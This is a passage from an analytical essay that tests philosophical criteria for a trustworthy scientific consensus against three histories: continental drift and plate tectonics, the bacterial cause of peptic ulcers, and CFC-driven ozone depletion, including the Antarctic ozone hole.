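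The boundary between disciplines raises the same difficulty. Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* describes drift as a theory discovered twice, first by geologists in Europe and its colonies and later, by accident, by North American geophysicists. In the 1920s, geophysics was the field most committed to fixed continents. In the 1960s, by Solomon's account, specialists in rock magnetism tended to accept drift first, followed by oceanographers, seismologists, specialists in rock strata and finally geologists who worked on the continents. A poll of only one of these groups could have produced almost any result, depending on the year.

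The philosopher David Harker objects that the community of geologists could easily have been more diverse while still denying drift, in which case Vickers's test would have endorsed an error. Vickers replies in *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?* that no actual consensus has met his criteria and then proved false. A more specific reply is that the American consensus lacked the people who knew the southern evidence, and adding many of them would probably have broken the agreement. Harker's objection is stronger against a purely demographic test, which a community could pass without including anyone who had worked in Africa. Under Miller's criteria, even that community would have been borderline in 1930, because it would have had no better answers to the evidence.

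### Plate tectonics as of about 1970

By 1970 the claim was that the Earth's outer layer consists of plates that move relative to one another and carry the continents. The calibration criterion looks met, because supporters shared a geometry for calculating plate motion and could check the results against the sea-floor stripes. Apparent consilience also looks met, because magnetism on land, magnetism at sea and the older evidence from rocks and fossils all seemed to support the claim. Jeffreys still rejected the theory, but other scientists had considered his objections for decades.

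Some of the reasons people changed their minds were less impressive. Solomon found that geologists tended to believe their own data or results from their own specialty, and those whose experiments had seemed to count against drift held out longer. Striking graphics that supporters showed at international conferences also influenced people, as did peer pressure. Solomon still considers the consensus appropriate, because plate tectonics had by then succeeded in every relevant field and no rival had successes of its own. Oreskes objects, in *The Devil is in the (historical) details*, that arguably no theory has ever met that standard, including plate tectonics. The criterion of apparent consilience is easier to meet, and it allows a scientist to learn about the evidence from a memorable slide.

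The diversity criterion is partly met. British, Canadian and American scientists from several specialties had reached the theory by different routes. The Navy paid for much of the marine data, but it was interested in military uses of the sea floor and had no obvious reason to favor moving continents. Oreskes counted more than two dozen key contributors, including women such as Tanya Atwater and Marie Tharp, in a 2013 commentary summarized in Physics Today's *Plate tectonics "holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change"*. But women and scientists from poorer countries were still rare in the field. In the Soviet Union, the influential geologist Vladimir Beloussov opposed the theory, so agreement was not yet fully worldwide.

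| Agreement | Consensus? | Calibration | Consilience | Diversity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans reject drift, about 1930 | Probably | Met | Partly met | Unmet | Fails |
| Americans reject drift, about 1950 | Probably | Met | Unmet | Unmet | Fails |
| Geologists worldwide reject drift, 1930 or 1950 | No | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | No consensus to assess |
| Geologists worldwide accept plate tectonics, about 1970 | Yes, with Soviet opposition | Met | Met | Partly met | Borderline |

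The criteria rank the sound consensus above the rejection of continental drift, but this is only one case, and its outcome is well known. The sound consensus falls short of a clear pass only on the diversity criterion. An assessor who cared mainly about diversity in the interests and specialties likely to bias this question would have passed it.

### Watching the continents move

Wegener died in Greenland on an expedition meant partly to measure the island's drift. According to Oreskes, plates move at average rates of 3 to 10 centimeters a year. At 5 centimeters a year, a continent moves one meter in twenty years, and surveyors in 1930 could not measure the width of an ocean that accurately. The lack of measured movement was therefore much weaker evidence against drift than it appeared, although nobody then knew the rates.

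Direct measurement of continental motion became possible in the 1980s. Radio telescopes on different continents recorded signals from the same distant galaxies, and small differences in arrival time gave the distance between the telescopes to within a few centimeters or better. Repeated observations over several years showed that these distances were changing. Laser ranging to satellites gave similar results, and GPS receivers on the ground now track the motion continuously. The North Atlantic widens by about 2 centimeters a year, which is relatively slow.

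Vickers regards the later measurements of drift as a particularly good test of a consensus, because scientists had agreed on drift before they had instruments that could observe it. The measurements confirm that the continents are moving now, at rates close to those geologists had inferred from the sea floor. They do not show what drives the plates. In *When is a Fact a Fact?* (Bacevic and Vickers), Vickers treats it as established that South America split from Africa some 140 million years ago, but says that experts can disagree seriously about why.

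## Would they have exposed the acid theory of peptic ulcers?

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. For most of the twentieth century, physicians treated ulcers as a problem of stomach acid. Researchers now blame many of them on *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that lives in the stomach, and doctors can cure those with antibiotics. An outsider had much less to notice here than in the case of continental drift, which was already in print as a complete rival theory when American geologists rejected it. Ulcer specialists had only scattered reports of stomach bacteria, mostly from people who did not think the bacteria caused ulcers.

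### Early reports of stomach bacteria

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, trace the early attempts to blame ulcers on germs. By 1875 researchers had seen bacteria from stomach ulcers under the microscope but could not tell which, if any, mattered. In 1907 Turck suspected *Bacillus coli*. From 1915 Edward Rosenow blamed streptococci that supposedly spread through the blood from infected teeth, tonsils and sinuses, and he advised surgeons to remove the infected tissue. Other researchers could not reproduce either man's results, and Rosenow's cure was dangerous and impractical. The bacterial theory had a poor record before anyone studied the right organism closely.

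Spiral bacteria were a better lead. Doenges reported them in the stomachs of monkeys and humans in 1938. Freedberg and Barron (1940), in *The presence of spirochetes in human gastric mucosa*, described them in stomach tissue from 13 of 35 patients with cancer or ulcers. They stressed that the bacteria show up best with a silver stain. They saw no sign that the bacteria caused disease. They read the paper to the American Gastro-Enterological Association in June 1940, so leading specialists had a chance to hear it.

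### Palmer's biopsies

In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, examined stomach tissue from 1,180 people. About a fifth were healthy and the rest had digestive complaints. He found no bacteria and attributed the earlier sightings to contamination.

Palmer had used haematoxylin and eosin, a pair of dyes that show the structure of tissue very well. As Šešelja and Straßer explain in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, this was the main difference between his method and the one that succeeded thirty years later, which used silver. In 1984 Rollason, Stone and Rhodes found spiral bacteria in 42.6% of 310 specimens and noted that haematoxylin and eosin showed them as faint curved shapes, most easily seen deep in the stomach's glands. Someone who did not expect them could easily have missed them. If they were as common among Palmer's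 subjects, he overlooked them in about 500 people.

A careful reader in 1954 could have noticed a problem without knowing any of this. Freedberg and Barron had found the bacteria in 37% of their patients. Even if only 1% of Palmer's subjects had carried them, the chance of finding none would have been 0.99¹¹⁸⁰, or about 7 in a million. Chance can't explain the difference between the two studies. Either the earlier samples were contaminated or Palmer's method could not detect what a silver stain could. Palmer cited Freedberg and Barron's paper, which contained the warning about stains, and syphilis researchers already used silver routinely. Restaining some of his specimens with silver would have done much to settle which explanation was right.

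### Treating the acid

The acid theory, for which Karl Schwarz coined the slogan "no acid, no ulcer" in 1910, had practical successes. The American surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that high acidity could produce ulcers by itself, and in 1943 he and a colleague introduced vagotomy, an operation that cuts the nerve controlling acid secretion. Radomski and colleagues describe it as the most effective and reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Cimetidine and ranitidine, drugs that reduce acid, then made it possible to heal ulcers without surgery. The philosopher Paul Thagard notes in *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (1997) that doctors knew the drugs controlled ulcers without curing them, since the ulcers often came back.

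A few doctors tried antibiotics. In Greece, John Lykoudis began treating ulcer patients with them in 1958, reportedly with great success, but he failed to publish his results and the authorities eventually fined him. An outsider in another country could hardly have heard of him. Radomski and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for English-language articles from 1954 to 1964. They found 136 that matched both "peptic ulcer" and words beginning with "acid", but only 8 that matched "peptic ulcer" and "antibiotic".

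### Warren and Marshall

Before the 1970s, pathologists seldom had good samples of stomach tissue. According to PathologyOutlines' *Helicobacter pylori, a carcinogen of gastric cancer*, Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, began getting them in 1979, when his hospital acquired a flexible endoscope. He saw a strange blue line on the surface of inflamed tissue and, at higher magnification, many small curved bacteria. Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, joined him in 1981. About thirty attempts to grow the bacteria failed, partly because the laboratory threw the plates away after two days. Over the Easter weekend of 1982, a culture stayed in the incubator for five days, and colonies appeared.

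Marshall and Warren (1984) used a silver stain to look for bacteria in 100 patients who had come for endoscopy. Their paper, *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis*, reports bacteria in 58 of them, including almost all those with ulcers or active inflammation of the stomach. According to Thagard, all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had the bacteria, as did 77% of those with stomach ulcers and 50% of those whose stomachs looked normal. If the bacteria were only as common in people with duodenal ulcers as in people with normal stomachs, the chance of finding them in all 13 would have been 0.5¹³, or about 1 in 8,000. This is good evidence of a link, but it doesn't show whether the bacteria cause ulcers.

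The Australian Gastroenterology Society accepted 59 of the 67 papers submitted for its 1983 meeting but rejected Marshall's. Martin Blaser, an American specialist in infectious diseases who heard Marshall speak that year, thought the claim was preposterous, though he later became a leading researcher on the bacterium. Still, *The Lancet*, one of the most prominent medical journals, published the study in 1984, which is evidence against suppression.

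Microbiologists traditionally prove that a germ causes a disease by meeting Koch's postulates. They must find the germ regularly in diseased tissue, grow it in pure culture, and produce the disease with the culture. After failing to infect pigs, Marshall swallowed a culture in 1984. Within about a week he was vomiting, and a biopsy showed the bacteria and an inflamed stomach. Thagard writes that the inflammation cleared up on its own, while Miller writes that Marshall cured himself with antibiotics. Either way, he had shown only that the bacteria cause inflammation, not that they cause ulcers.

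### The treatment trials

Stronger evidence came from patients whose infections doctors had cured. In a trial published in 1988, Marshall, Warren and colleagues treated 100 people who had a duodenal ulcer and the infection. Each patient took either cimetidine or bismuth, a metal compound that inhibits the bacteria, along with an antibiotic or a placebo. By Thagard's account, ulcers healed in 92% of the patients free of the bacteria at ten weeks and in 61% of the others. Over twelve months, ulcers came back in 21% of patients without the infection and 84% of those who still had it.

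These figures compare patients by whether their infection had cleared, not by their randomly assigned treatment, so some other difference between the groups could have contributed. Critics also suspected that bismuth healed ulcers by acting on the stomach lining. Bismuth darkens the stools, so patients could guess what they were taking. In 1993 Austrian researchers answered the objection about bismuth with a trial that didn't use it. Relapse fell from 85% to 2%, according to Thagard. In an American trial, ulcers returned within two years in 95% of patients healed by ranitidine alone.

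In February 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients infected with the bacteria. It called the drop in relapses the strongest evidence that the bacteria contribute to ulcers. The next year John Graham objected in *The Lancet* that nobody had met Koch's postulates for ulcers. Thagard replies that curing a disease by removing a germ is also an experimental test of its cause. Physicians have accepted bacterial causes for leprosy and typhoid fever without reproducing the human illness in animals.

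### Scoring the consensus in 1960 and 1980

Miller uses ulcers as an example of a misguided consensus but does not grade the case, so this report applies his definitions to grade it. The grades depend on what physicians agreed about, and "acid causes ulcers" is too simple a summary of that. Many researchers of the 1940s and 1950s blamed a combination of acid, stress, heredity and a weak stomach lining. In a 1950 book, Sullivan and McKell expressed this as a ratio of the factors promoting ulcers to the patient's resistance, and they did not include bacteria.

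Nearly all of them could have accepted the claim that ulcers form when acid overcomes the resistance of the lining, and that infection plays no important part. Few stated the part about infection, but most took it for granted in their research, so it belongs to the consensus in Miller's sense.

*Social calibration* looks partly met for 1960. Surgeons and physiologists measured acid secretion, while followers of the psychoanalyst Franz Alexander looked for suppressed wishes, such as a desire to be fed. These groups could not easily have settled a dispute by a common standard. By the early 1980s the stress theory had given way to an emphasis on excess acid, so the criterion looks met for 1980.

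*Apparent consilience* is harder to grade, but "partly met" seems fair. In 1960 the animal experiments, the results of surgery and Palmer's biopsies all seemed to support the consensus. Published evidence against it included the reports of bacteria by Doenges and by Freedberg and Barron. In 1946 Barber and Franklin had also discussed the bacterial theory seriously in the *British Medical Journal* and looked for bacteria in ulcer patients during operations. In the late 1950s Lieber and Lefèvre found that an antibiotic reduced the ammonia in stomach juice, which suggested that bacteria were making it. None of this showed that bacteria cause ulcers. Palmer had responded to the reports of bacteria, but his response was weak because he had not used the recommended stain.

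By 1980 the evidence against the acid theory was stronger. Steer and Colin-Jones had reported in 1975, in the specialist journal *Gut*, that bacteria on the stomach lining were associated with stomach ulcers, though they misidentified the species. Another group described similar bacteria in 1979. Any gastroenterologist who followed the journals could have known this, yet most physicians still believed that the stomach was sterile apart from bacteria passing through. The frequent relapses are limited evidence against the acid theory, because it also predicts that ulcers will return once a patient stops suppressing acid. The criterion is again partly met, but only barely, and a stricter assessor could reasonably judge it unmet.

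*Social diversity* is partly met at both dates. Surgeons, physicians, physiologists and psychiatrists worked on ulcers in many countries, but few bacteriologists did. By 1980 the makers of acid-reducing drugs had a large financial stake in whether acid caused ulcers. It is unclear how much ulcer research they paid for. If they paid for most of it, the grade should be lower.

| Acid consensus | Calibration | Consilience | Diversity | Result |
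|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1960 | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Borderline |
| About 1980 | Met | Partly met, close to unmet | Partly met | Borderline, or fails on a stricter reading |

The criteria rate the acid consensus as borderline, so they don't wrongly pass it, but they don't clearly expose it either. Plate tectonics in 1970 was also borderline, so an outsider who looked only at the overall result could not have told the sound consensus from the faulty one. The individual grades are more informative, because the geologists fell short only on diversity, while the ulcer specialists also had weak answers to contrary evidence.

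### Why the agreement lasted

Several philosophers have tried to explain the error, and their explanations differ on whether anybody could have spotted it at the time.

Miller names three influences that happened to favor the same view, as Solomon's account of consensus would predict: Palmer's standing in the profession, the belief that acid kills bacteria, and the interests of drug companies, which earned more from drugs that patients kept taking than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. An observer could have known about all three. But cimetidine and ranitidine arrived only in the 1970s, so profits from them can't explain the agreement of 1960, although they may have slowed its collapse.

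The belief about acid fits the dates better, and it was reasonable, though incomplete. In 1960 nobody knew that *H. pylori* survives by burrowing under the stomach's mucus and producing ammonia, which neutralizes the acid around it. But researchers had pointed out as early as 1925 that some bacteria resist acid better than others, so an outsider could have seen that the general rule did not exclude every species.

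Thagard explains the resistance to Marshall by how well the competing hypotheses fitted with specialists' other beliefs. In his theory of explanatory coherence, a hypothesis gains support from the evidence it explains and loses support when it contradicts or competes with other accepted claims. People accept the set of claims that best satisfies these constraints overall. In 1983 the bacterial theory contradicted the belief in a sterile stomach and competed with an acid theory that explained why acid-reducing drugs worked. Contamination could explain what Warren had seen, so rejecting the bacterial theory was coherent. By 1995 the belief in a sterile stomach was gone and several trials had shown that antibiotics cure ulcers.

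If Thagard is right, an observer who shared the specialists' beliefs in 1980 had no good reason to prefer the bacterial theory. But to doubt the consensus, the observer only needed to notice that published studies contradicted one of its assumptions. Miller complains that Thagard leaves out money and status without justifying the omission, though Thagard does say that coherence is only part of the explanation.

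Kevin Zollman blamed the way results spread. In his 2010 computer model, scientists repeatedly choose between two methods whose success rates they don't know. Each uses the method that currently looks better, then learns from the results of everyone in contact. A scientist's initial opinion of a method counts as α imaginary successes and β imaginary failures. After s real successes in n trials, the estimated success rate is

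(α + s) / (α + β + n).

Scientists can't learn how well a method works if none of them uses it. Suppose one method works 80% of the time but they all estimate 25%, while another works 75% of the time and they all estimate that correctly. They will probably all keep using the worse method. In Zollman's simulations, groups in which everybody saw all the results made this kind of mistake more often than groups in which each scientist heard from only two others, because a misleading early result turned everyone away from the better method at once. But when the scientists started with very firm opinions, the groups that shared all their results did best.

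Zollman thought that Palmer's study had this effect on ulcer research. Each scientist reasonably trusted a large and careful study, and together they gave up the better theory. On this account, the warning sign would have been that a whole field dropped a line of research because of one result, since an observer would have found no fault in any individual's reasoning. A weakness of the comparison is that the model's two methods succeeded 50% and 49.9% of the time, so a misleading run of results was easy to get and hard to correct. Antibiotics, by contrast, reduced relapses so much that even a few groups who kept testing them would probably have noticed.

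To check the history behind this use of the model, Radomski and colleagues searched the text of 162 English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the years before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those merely listed them among other factors. The string "acid" appeared in 145. Researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer published, so his study can't have been the main reason they did. This also weakens Miller's appeal to Palmer's standing. The search does not cover work in other languages, and 132 of the 184 papers it first identified came from the United States. It also can't show why researchers lost interest, though the failures of Turck and Rosenow and the success of vagotomy are plausible reasons.

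Radomski and colleagues add that a widely read study should attract critics as well as believers, so it would be odd if everybody had read Palmer's study without noticing the problem with its stain. Šešelja and Straßer suggest that information spread too little, since the case for silver staining had already been published. They think the bacterial theory was worth pursuing in the 1950s, even after Palmer's study.

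Anyone who surveyed the journals in 1953 could have seen that hardly anybody was testing whether bacteria cause ulcers. None of Miller's criteria directly covers whether researchers are still testing a consensus. Apparent consilience requires a community to deal with the contrary evidence that exists, but a community that has stopped looking for such evidence will have little to deal with. It would be useful to add a count of recent studies that could have refuted the consensus to the criteria.

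### How much of the acid theory was wrong?

The acid theory was later judged partly right, because acid still has a role in ulcers. The infection appears to increase acid secretion, so acid may be part of how bacteria produce an ulcer. In a Dutch trial that Thagard cites, bismuth and antibiotics cured 83% of patients, and adding an acid-reducing drug raised the cure rate to 98%.

The bacterium doesn't cause all ulcers. Anti-inflammatory painkillers such as aspirin and ibuprofen also cause them, and in the mid-1990s Thagard attributed 30 to 35% of stomach ulcers to these drugs. That share depends on how many people take the drugs and how many carry the infection, so it may well be different today. Most infected people never get an ulcer, so infection alone doesn't explain who gets ill. The commentary *Helicobacters are indigenous to the human stomach* points out that people have probably carried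 the bacterium since long before ulcers became common, and it attributes duodenal ulcers to modern changes in the stomach's microbes.

| Part of the acid theory | Later verdict |
|---|---|
| Acid contributes to ulcers | Confirmed |
| Reducing acid heals ulcers | Confirmed, but they often return while the infection lasts |
| Excess acid is usually the underlying cause | Mostly overturned |
| Infection plays no important part | Overturned |

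A defender of Miller's criteria could score only the consensus that acid contributes, which did fairly well and proved true, while a critic could score the consensus about infection, which did about as well and proved false. Stating the claim before looking up the verdict prevents this, but it is difficult when the mistake is an assumption that people rarely put into words. An outsider in 1960 would have read many papers about acid and few that denied a role for bacteria.

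The distinction also mattered to patients. A doctor who relied on the consensus in 1980 and prescribed cimetidine gave a treatment that worked for a while, and the mistake was to think that nothing better was possible.

### Would a more diverse profession have noticed?

Agreement across many countries did not prevent the error. Papers on the causes of ulcers came from the United States, Europe and southern Asia, and doctors there could read the same journals and learn the same physiology. Geologists who had never worked in the Southern Hemisphere could reject continental drift more easily, but ulcer patients lived everywhere, and no country's doctors were clearly better placed to observe the bacteria.

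More social diversity might have corrected some other mistakes. In 1935 a physician named Robinson argued that only slender white people got peptic ulcers, because their build disposed them to mental instability. Doctors who treated ulcers in other people could have contradicted this, and by 1951 a Calcutta journal had published a study of ulcers in India. But that study was about diet, and correcting Robinson would not have led anyone to *H. pylori*.

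Variety in training would probably have helped more. Warren was a pathologist, and Marshall had a background in infectious diseases and was new to gastroenterology. According to Thagard, bacteriologists quickly accepted that a new species lived in the stomach, while many gastroenterologists found it much harder to consider that it might cause ulcers. But in 1980, only an assessor who already took infection seriously as a possible cause would have seen bacteriologists as a missing group. The published sightings were reason enough to take infection seriously, but the assessor would have had to find them.

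## Would they have supported the consensus on ozone depletion?

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 35 kilometers up, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy some of this ozone. They were right, but most of them expected the losses to be slow and modest. Nobody predicted the hole that was already opening over Antarctica every spring. The community's sound consensus therefore had a mistake inside it, which makes three claims worth scoring separately:

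- CFCs reduce ozone below the level it would otherwise have.
- The losses will be slow and modest everywhere.
- Chlorine from CFCs causes the Antarctic hole.

The grades below apply Miller's definitions and do not come from any published scoring.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what happens to CFCs after people release them. Near the ground, almost nothing does. The gases hardly react with anything, rain doesn't wash them out, and they don't absorb the kinds of sunlight that reach the lower atmosphere. Over the years they rise unbroken into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 175 to 220 nanometers splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can then take part in two reactions:

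Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and produces chlorine monoxide (ClO). The second uses up a free oxygen atom, which could otherwise have helped to make new ozone, and releases the chlorine atom. The cycle then starts again, so a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. It stops when the chlorine ends up in a compound that does not destroy ozone, usually hydrogen chloride (HCl) or chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). Chemists call these compounds reservoirs, and over most of the world they hold most of the chlorine in the stratosphere.

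The damage builds up slowly. If manufacturers release P each year and a molecule lasts τ years on average, the total in the atmosphere levels off at P × τ. In the early 1970s the atmosphere held about 5P. Molina and Rowland estimated τ at 40 to 150 years, so even without growth in production, the total would eventually be 8 to 30 times as large. The lack of visible damage in 1974 was therefore weak evidence of safety.

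Antarctic winters release the chlorine from its reservoirs. A ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, isolates the air over the continent, which gets so cold that thin clouds of ice and nitric acid form in the stratosphere. The two reservoirs react with each other on the surfaces of the cloud particles:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, it splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms. These destroy ozone through a different cycle, in which two ClO molecules join and sunlight then frees both chlorine atoms. Overall, the cycle turns two ozone molecules into three oxygen molecules. Unlike the first cycle, it doesn't need free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower stratosphere near the pole. It can remove most of the ozone at some heights within weeks.

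### Estimates that kept changing

Molina and Rowland's warning quickly led to official studies. In 1975 a US federal task force called CFCs a legitimate cause for concern. *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* (1977) describes two reports that the Academy released on September 13, 1976, one on the chemistry and measurements and the other on the environmental effects. The Academy supported the hypothesis but advised the government to postpone regulation, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline of the controversy.

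The Academy's estimate of the eventual loss then changed several times. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that it had risen from 7.5% in 1976 to 16.5% in 1979, with half of it due in the next 30 years. The Academy's 1982 report lowered the estimate to between 5 and 9%, and its 1984 report to between 2 and 4%. *The Hole Story* (1992), a skeptical magazine article in *Reason*, points out that by 1984 the Academy thought total ozone might increase. A possible increase was compatible with the first claim, because other gases such as methane could add ozone while CFCs removed it.

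The estimates changed mainly because chemists kept remeasuring reaction rates. In 1977, for example, they found that one reaction between two trace gases was far faster than they had believed, which raised the predicted loss. The differences mattered to the public because, according to the Academy's 1982 prediction, each 1% loss of ozone would cause 12,000 to 30,000 additional cases of skin cancer (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

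Governments and their advisers disagreed about how seriously to take such numbers. Jacobs mentions a British government report that described them as of doubtful significance, given how little anyone understood about ozone depletion. Brasseur reviewed the studies that official bodies published after 1976 and found that these bodies sometimes disagreed sharply. They disagreed mostly about the size of the effect, and few specialists doubted that chlorine destroys ozone.

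Nobody had yet measured a loss. An industry assessment from 1981, now in UNEP's archive, lists three statistical analyses of the world's ground stations for 1970 to 1979:

| Group | Change in total ozone, 1970–79 |
|---|---|
| University of Wisconsin | +0.8% ± 1.35% |
| Princeton University | +1.7% ± 2.0% |
| DuPont | +1.0% ± 1.2% |

All three ranges include zero, and none extends to a loss of much more than half a percent. The Academy's 1979 forecast implied an average loss of about 2.8% per decade over the following 30 years, but less in the 1970s, when there was less chlorine in the stratosphere. The measurements did not support the forecast and could not refute it, but they fit the view that any losses would be small and slow.

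### The hole that the models had missed

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since the 1950s. In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that the average for October, which is spring in Antarctica, had dropped from about 300 Dobson units to about 200. At ground-level pressure and 0 °C, 100 Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimeter thick, so the drop was equivalent to a layer thinning from roughly three millimeters to two. The hole had been opening every spring since the 1970s, according to Discover's *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action*.

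The three scientists blamed CFCs, partly because ozone over Halley had fallen as CFCs rose. This was weak evidence, since anything that had increased steadily since the 1960s would have shown the same correlation. Existing theory didn't help them much. Christie (2001) explains in *The Ozone Layer*, a philosophical history of the subject, that models had always put the greatest losses at high altitudes over the tropics. The usual reactions could not produce a hole over Antarctica, so Christie concludes that any explanation needed new chemistry.

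Others had seen signs of the hole before 1985. Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese researcher, found very low ozone over the Syowa station in the spring of 1982 and presented the data at a symposium in Greece in 1984, where they attracted little attention. A NASA satellite was also recording the hole, but NASA's software marked readings below 180 Dobson units as suspect. When scientists checked those readings against an instrument at the South Pole, its faulty data showed normal levels. The scientists' suspicion was understandable, since the usual seasonal levels plotted in *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (Rowland, 2006) for four stations from Leningrad to Australia lie roughly between 250 and 450 units.

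### Three explanations and two aircraft

By 1986 scientists had proposed three kinds of explanation for the ozone hole. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist (not the philosopher Miriam Solomon), and several colleagues argued that chlorine became active on the surfaces of polar clouds. Others thought strong solar activity around 1980 had created nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone. A third group thought the winds had changed and ozone-poor air was rising from below.

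These theories made different predictions about the air inside the hole. In 1986, Solomon led an expedition to Antarctica, where ground instruments found a lot of active chlorine and little nitrogen dioxide. The next year, two NASA aircraft flew from Punta Arenas in Chile into the hole. Serious Science's *Biosphere — Climate Interactions* puts the number of scientists involved at 150.

| Explanation | Prediction for air inside the hole | Result in 1987 |
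|---|---|---|
| Chlorine activated on clouds | Much chlorine monoxide, little active nitrogen | Both found |
| Nitrogen oxides from solar activity | Much active nitrogen | Very little found |
| Air rising from below | Much nitrous oxide, a gas from the lower atmosphere | Little found, so the air had been sinking |

The timing was as informative as the amounts. On August 23, chlorine monoxide rose steeply as the plane entered the vortex, but ozone there was still near its usual level. By September 16, more than half the ozone at that height was gone, and along the flight path ozone fell wherever chlorine monoxide rose, even over short distances. This is much better evidence than two matching trends over several decades, because any other cause would have had to vary with the chlorine from place to place as well as over time.

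Some people who had favored other explanations changed their minds. According to a Macmillan textbook, Paul Newman, an ozone modeler at NASA, believed in the solar explanation until the chlorine monoxide measurements from Solomon's team arrived by fax. *Chlorine and stratospheric ozone*, Christie's earlier thesis, identifies a crucial experiment (one whose result decides between rival theories) in this investigation.

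In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists whom NASA had organized with other agencies, reported that yearly average ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0% between 1969 and 1986 at latitudes from 30 to 64 degrees north. The winter loss was 2.3 to 6.2%. The panel had corrected the ground stations' records and allowed for natural cycles. Earlier analysts had mostly looked for a single trend across all months, which made a loss concentrated in winter harder to detect. The panel also concluded that chlorine from human sources was the main cause of the Antarctic hole.

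### Scoring the three claims

*Social calibration* looks met for the first claim by 1976. Specialists in several countries used the same reactions, laboratory rates and kinds of model, and meant the same thing by "CFCs deplete ozone". The British doubts were about the numbers. The criterion also looks met for the second claim, since people who disagreed about whether the eventual loss would be 3% or 16% still expected it to be gradual. It is met for the third claim by 1988, after the supporters of rival theories had accepted the same measurements as a test.

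Before 1985, the first claim only partly meets the criterion of *apparent consilience*. Laboratory experiments had shown that the reactions occur, and balloon flights had found CFCs and chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, as the theory required. But the predicted loss of ozone existed only in models. By the spring of 1988, the claim meets the criterion, because scientists had measured losses over Antarctica and the northern continents.

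For the second claim, the criterion is partly met in 1984, but only barely. The models agreed with one another and the station records showed no loss, but the models were not independent because they all left out reactions on surfaces. Molina and Rowland had stated in 1974 that their calculations covered only reactions between gases, and that almost nothing was known about how chlorine reacts on particles in the stratosphere. In 1982 a satellite team reported that clouds are common in the polar stratosphere in winter. By 1984 Rowland's laboratory had also found that chlorine nitrate reacts readily with hydrogen chloride on the walls of a container.

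An outsider who knew all this could not have predicted the hole. Even so, published work showed that the models omitted a whole class of reactions, and that the Academy had cut its estimate to less than a quarter of its earlier value in five years. Either fact was a reason to doubt the forecast of small losses while still accepting the basic chemistry. "Ignored" is a slightly harsh word for what the modelers did, because nobody had the measurements needed to include surface reactions properly. But they seldom widened their range of possible losses to account for the omission.

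There was no consensus on the third claim to score in 1986. In 1988 the claim met the consilience criterion, because evidence came from laboratories, ground instruments, satellites and aircraft, and there were good answers to both rival theories.

*Social diversity* is partly met throughout. Researchers came from universities, government agencies and companies in several countries, but nearly all were from rich countries and most were men. Plate tectonics in 1970 got the same grade for similar reasons. The CFC manufacturers, whose interests were the most likely to bias this question, had come to agree with everyone else's conclusions by the spring of 1988.

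| Claim | As of | Calibration | Consilience | Diversity | Result | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs reduce ozone | 1976 and 1984 | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Borderline | Confirmed |
| CFCs reduce ozone | Spring 1988 | Met | Met | Partly met | Borderline | Confirmed |
| Losses will be slow and modest | 1984 | Met | Partly met, close to unmet | Partly met | Borderline, or fails on a stricter reading | Overturned |
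| CFC chlorine causes the hole | 1986 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | No consensus to assess | Confirmed |
| CFC chlorine causes the hole | Spring 1988 | Met | Met | Partly met | Borderline | Confirmed |

By 1988, the two confirmed claims have the same grades as plate tectonics, while the mistaken forecast has the same grades as the acid theory of ulcers in 1980. This gives some support for paying more attention to consilience than to the overall result, although five examples are very few and the same person graded all of them. Focusing on consilience would not have helped much in 1984, when the true claim and the false one had almost the same grades.

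People with opposed interests also supported the false claim. Manufacturers welcomed low estimates, but the Academy's scientists, who had no stake in CFCs, produced them. Diversity of interests did not prevent the error because everyone used the same models. The correction came from people measuring ozone in a place that the models gave no reason to monitor.

### The manufacturers change their position

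DuPont made 20 to 25% of the world's CFCs, according to Montague's environmental newsletter, so it had much to lose if the theory was right. Greenpeace's critical history *Du Pont* quotes the company's board chair calling the theory "a science fiction tale" in 1975. In 1979 the company still stressed that nobody had detected any depletion, which was true at the time.

DuPont used the same argument in its 1986 position statement, writing that measurements showed no persistent change in total global ozone over 20 years and that models predicted no significant change for at least several decades. The second claim restated the mistaken consensus. The Halley data had been published months earlier, but they concerned one region and DuPont's statement was about the global total.

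Later in 1986 DuPont publicly supported worldwide limits on CFC production. But on March 4, 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three US senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts in emissions. The Ozone Trends Panel, which included the DuPont scientist Mack McFarland, announced its findings on March 15. On March 24 DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

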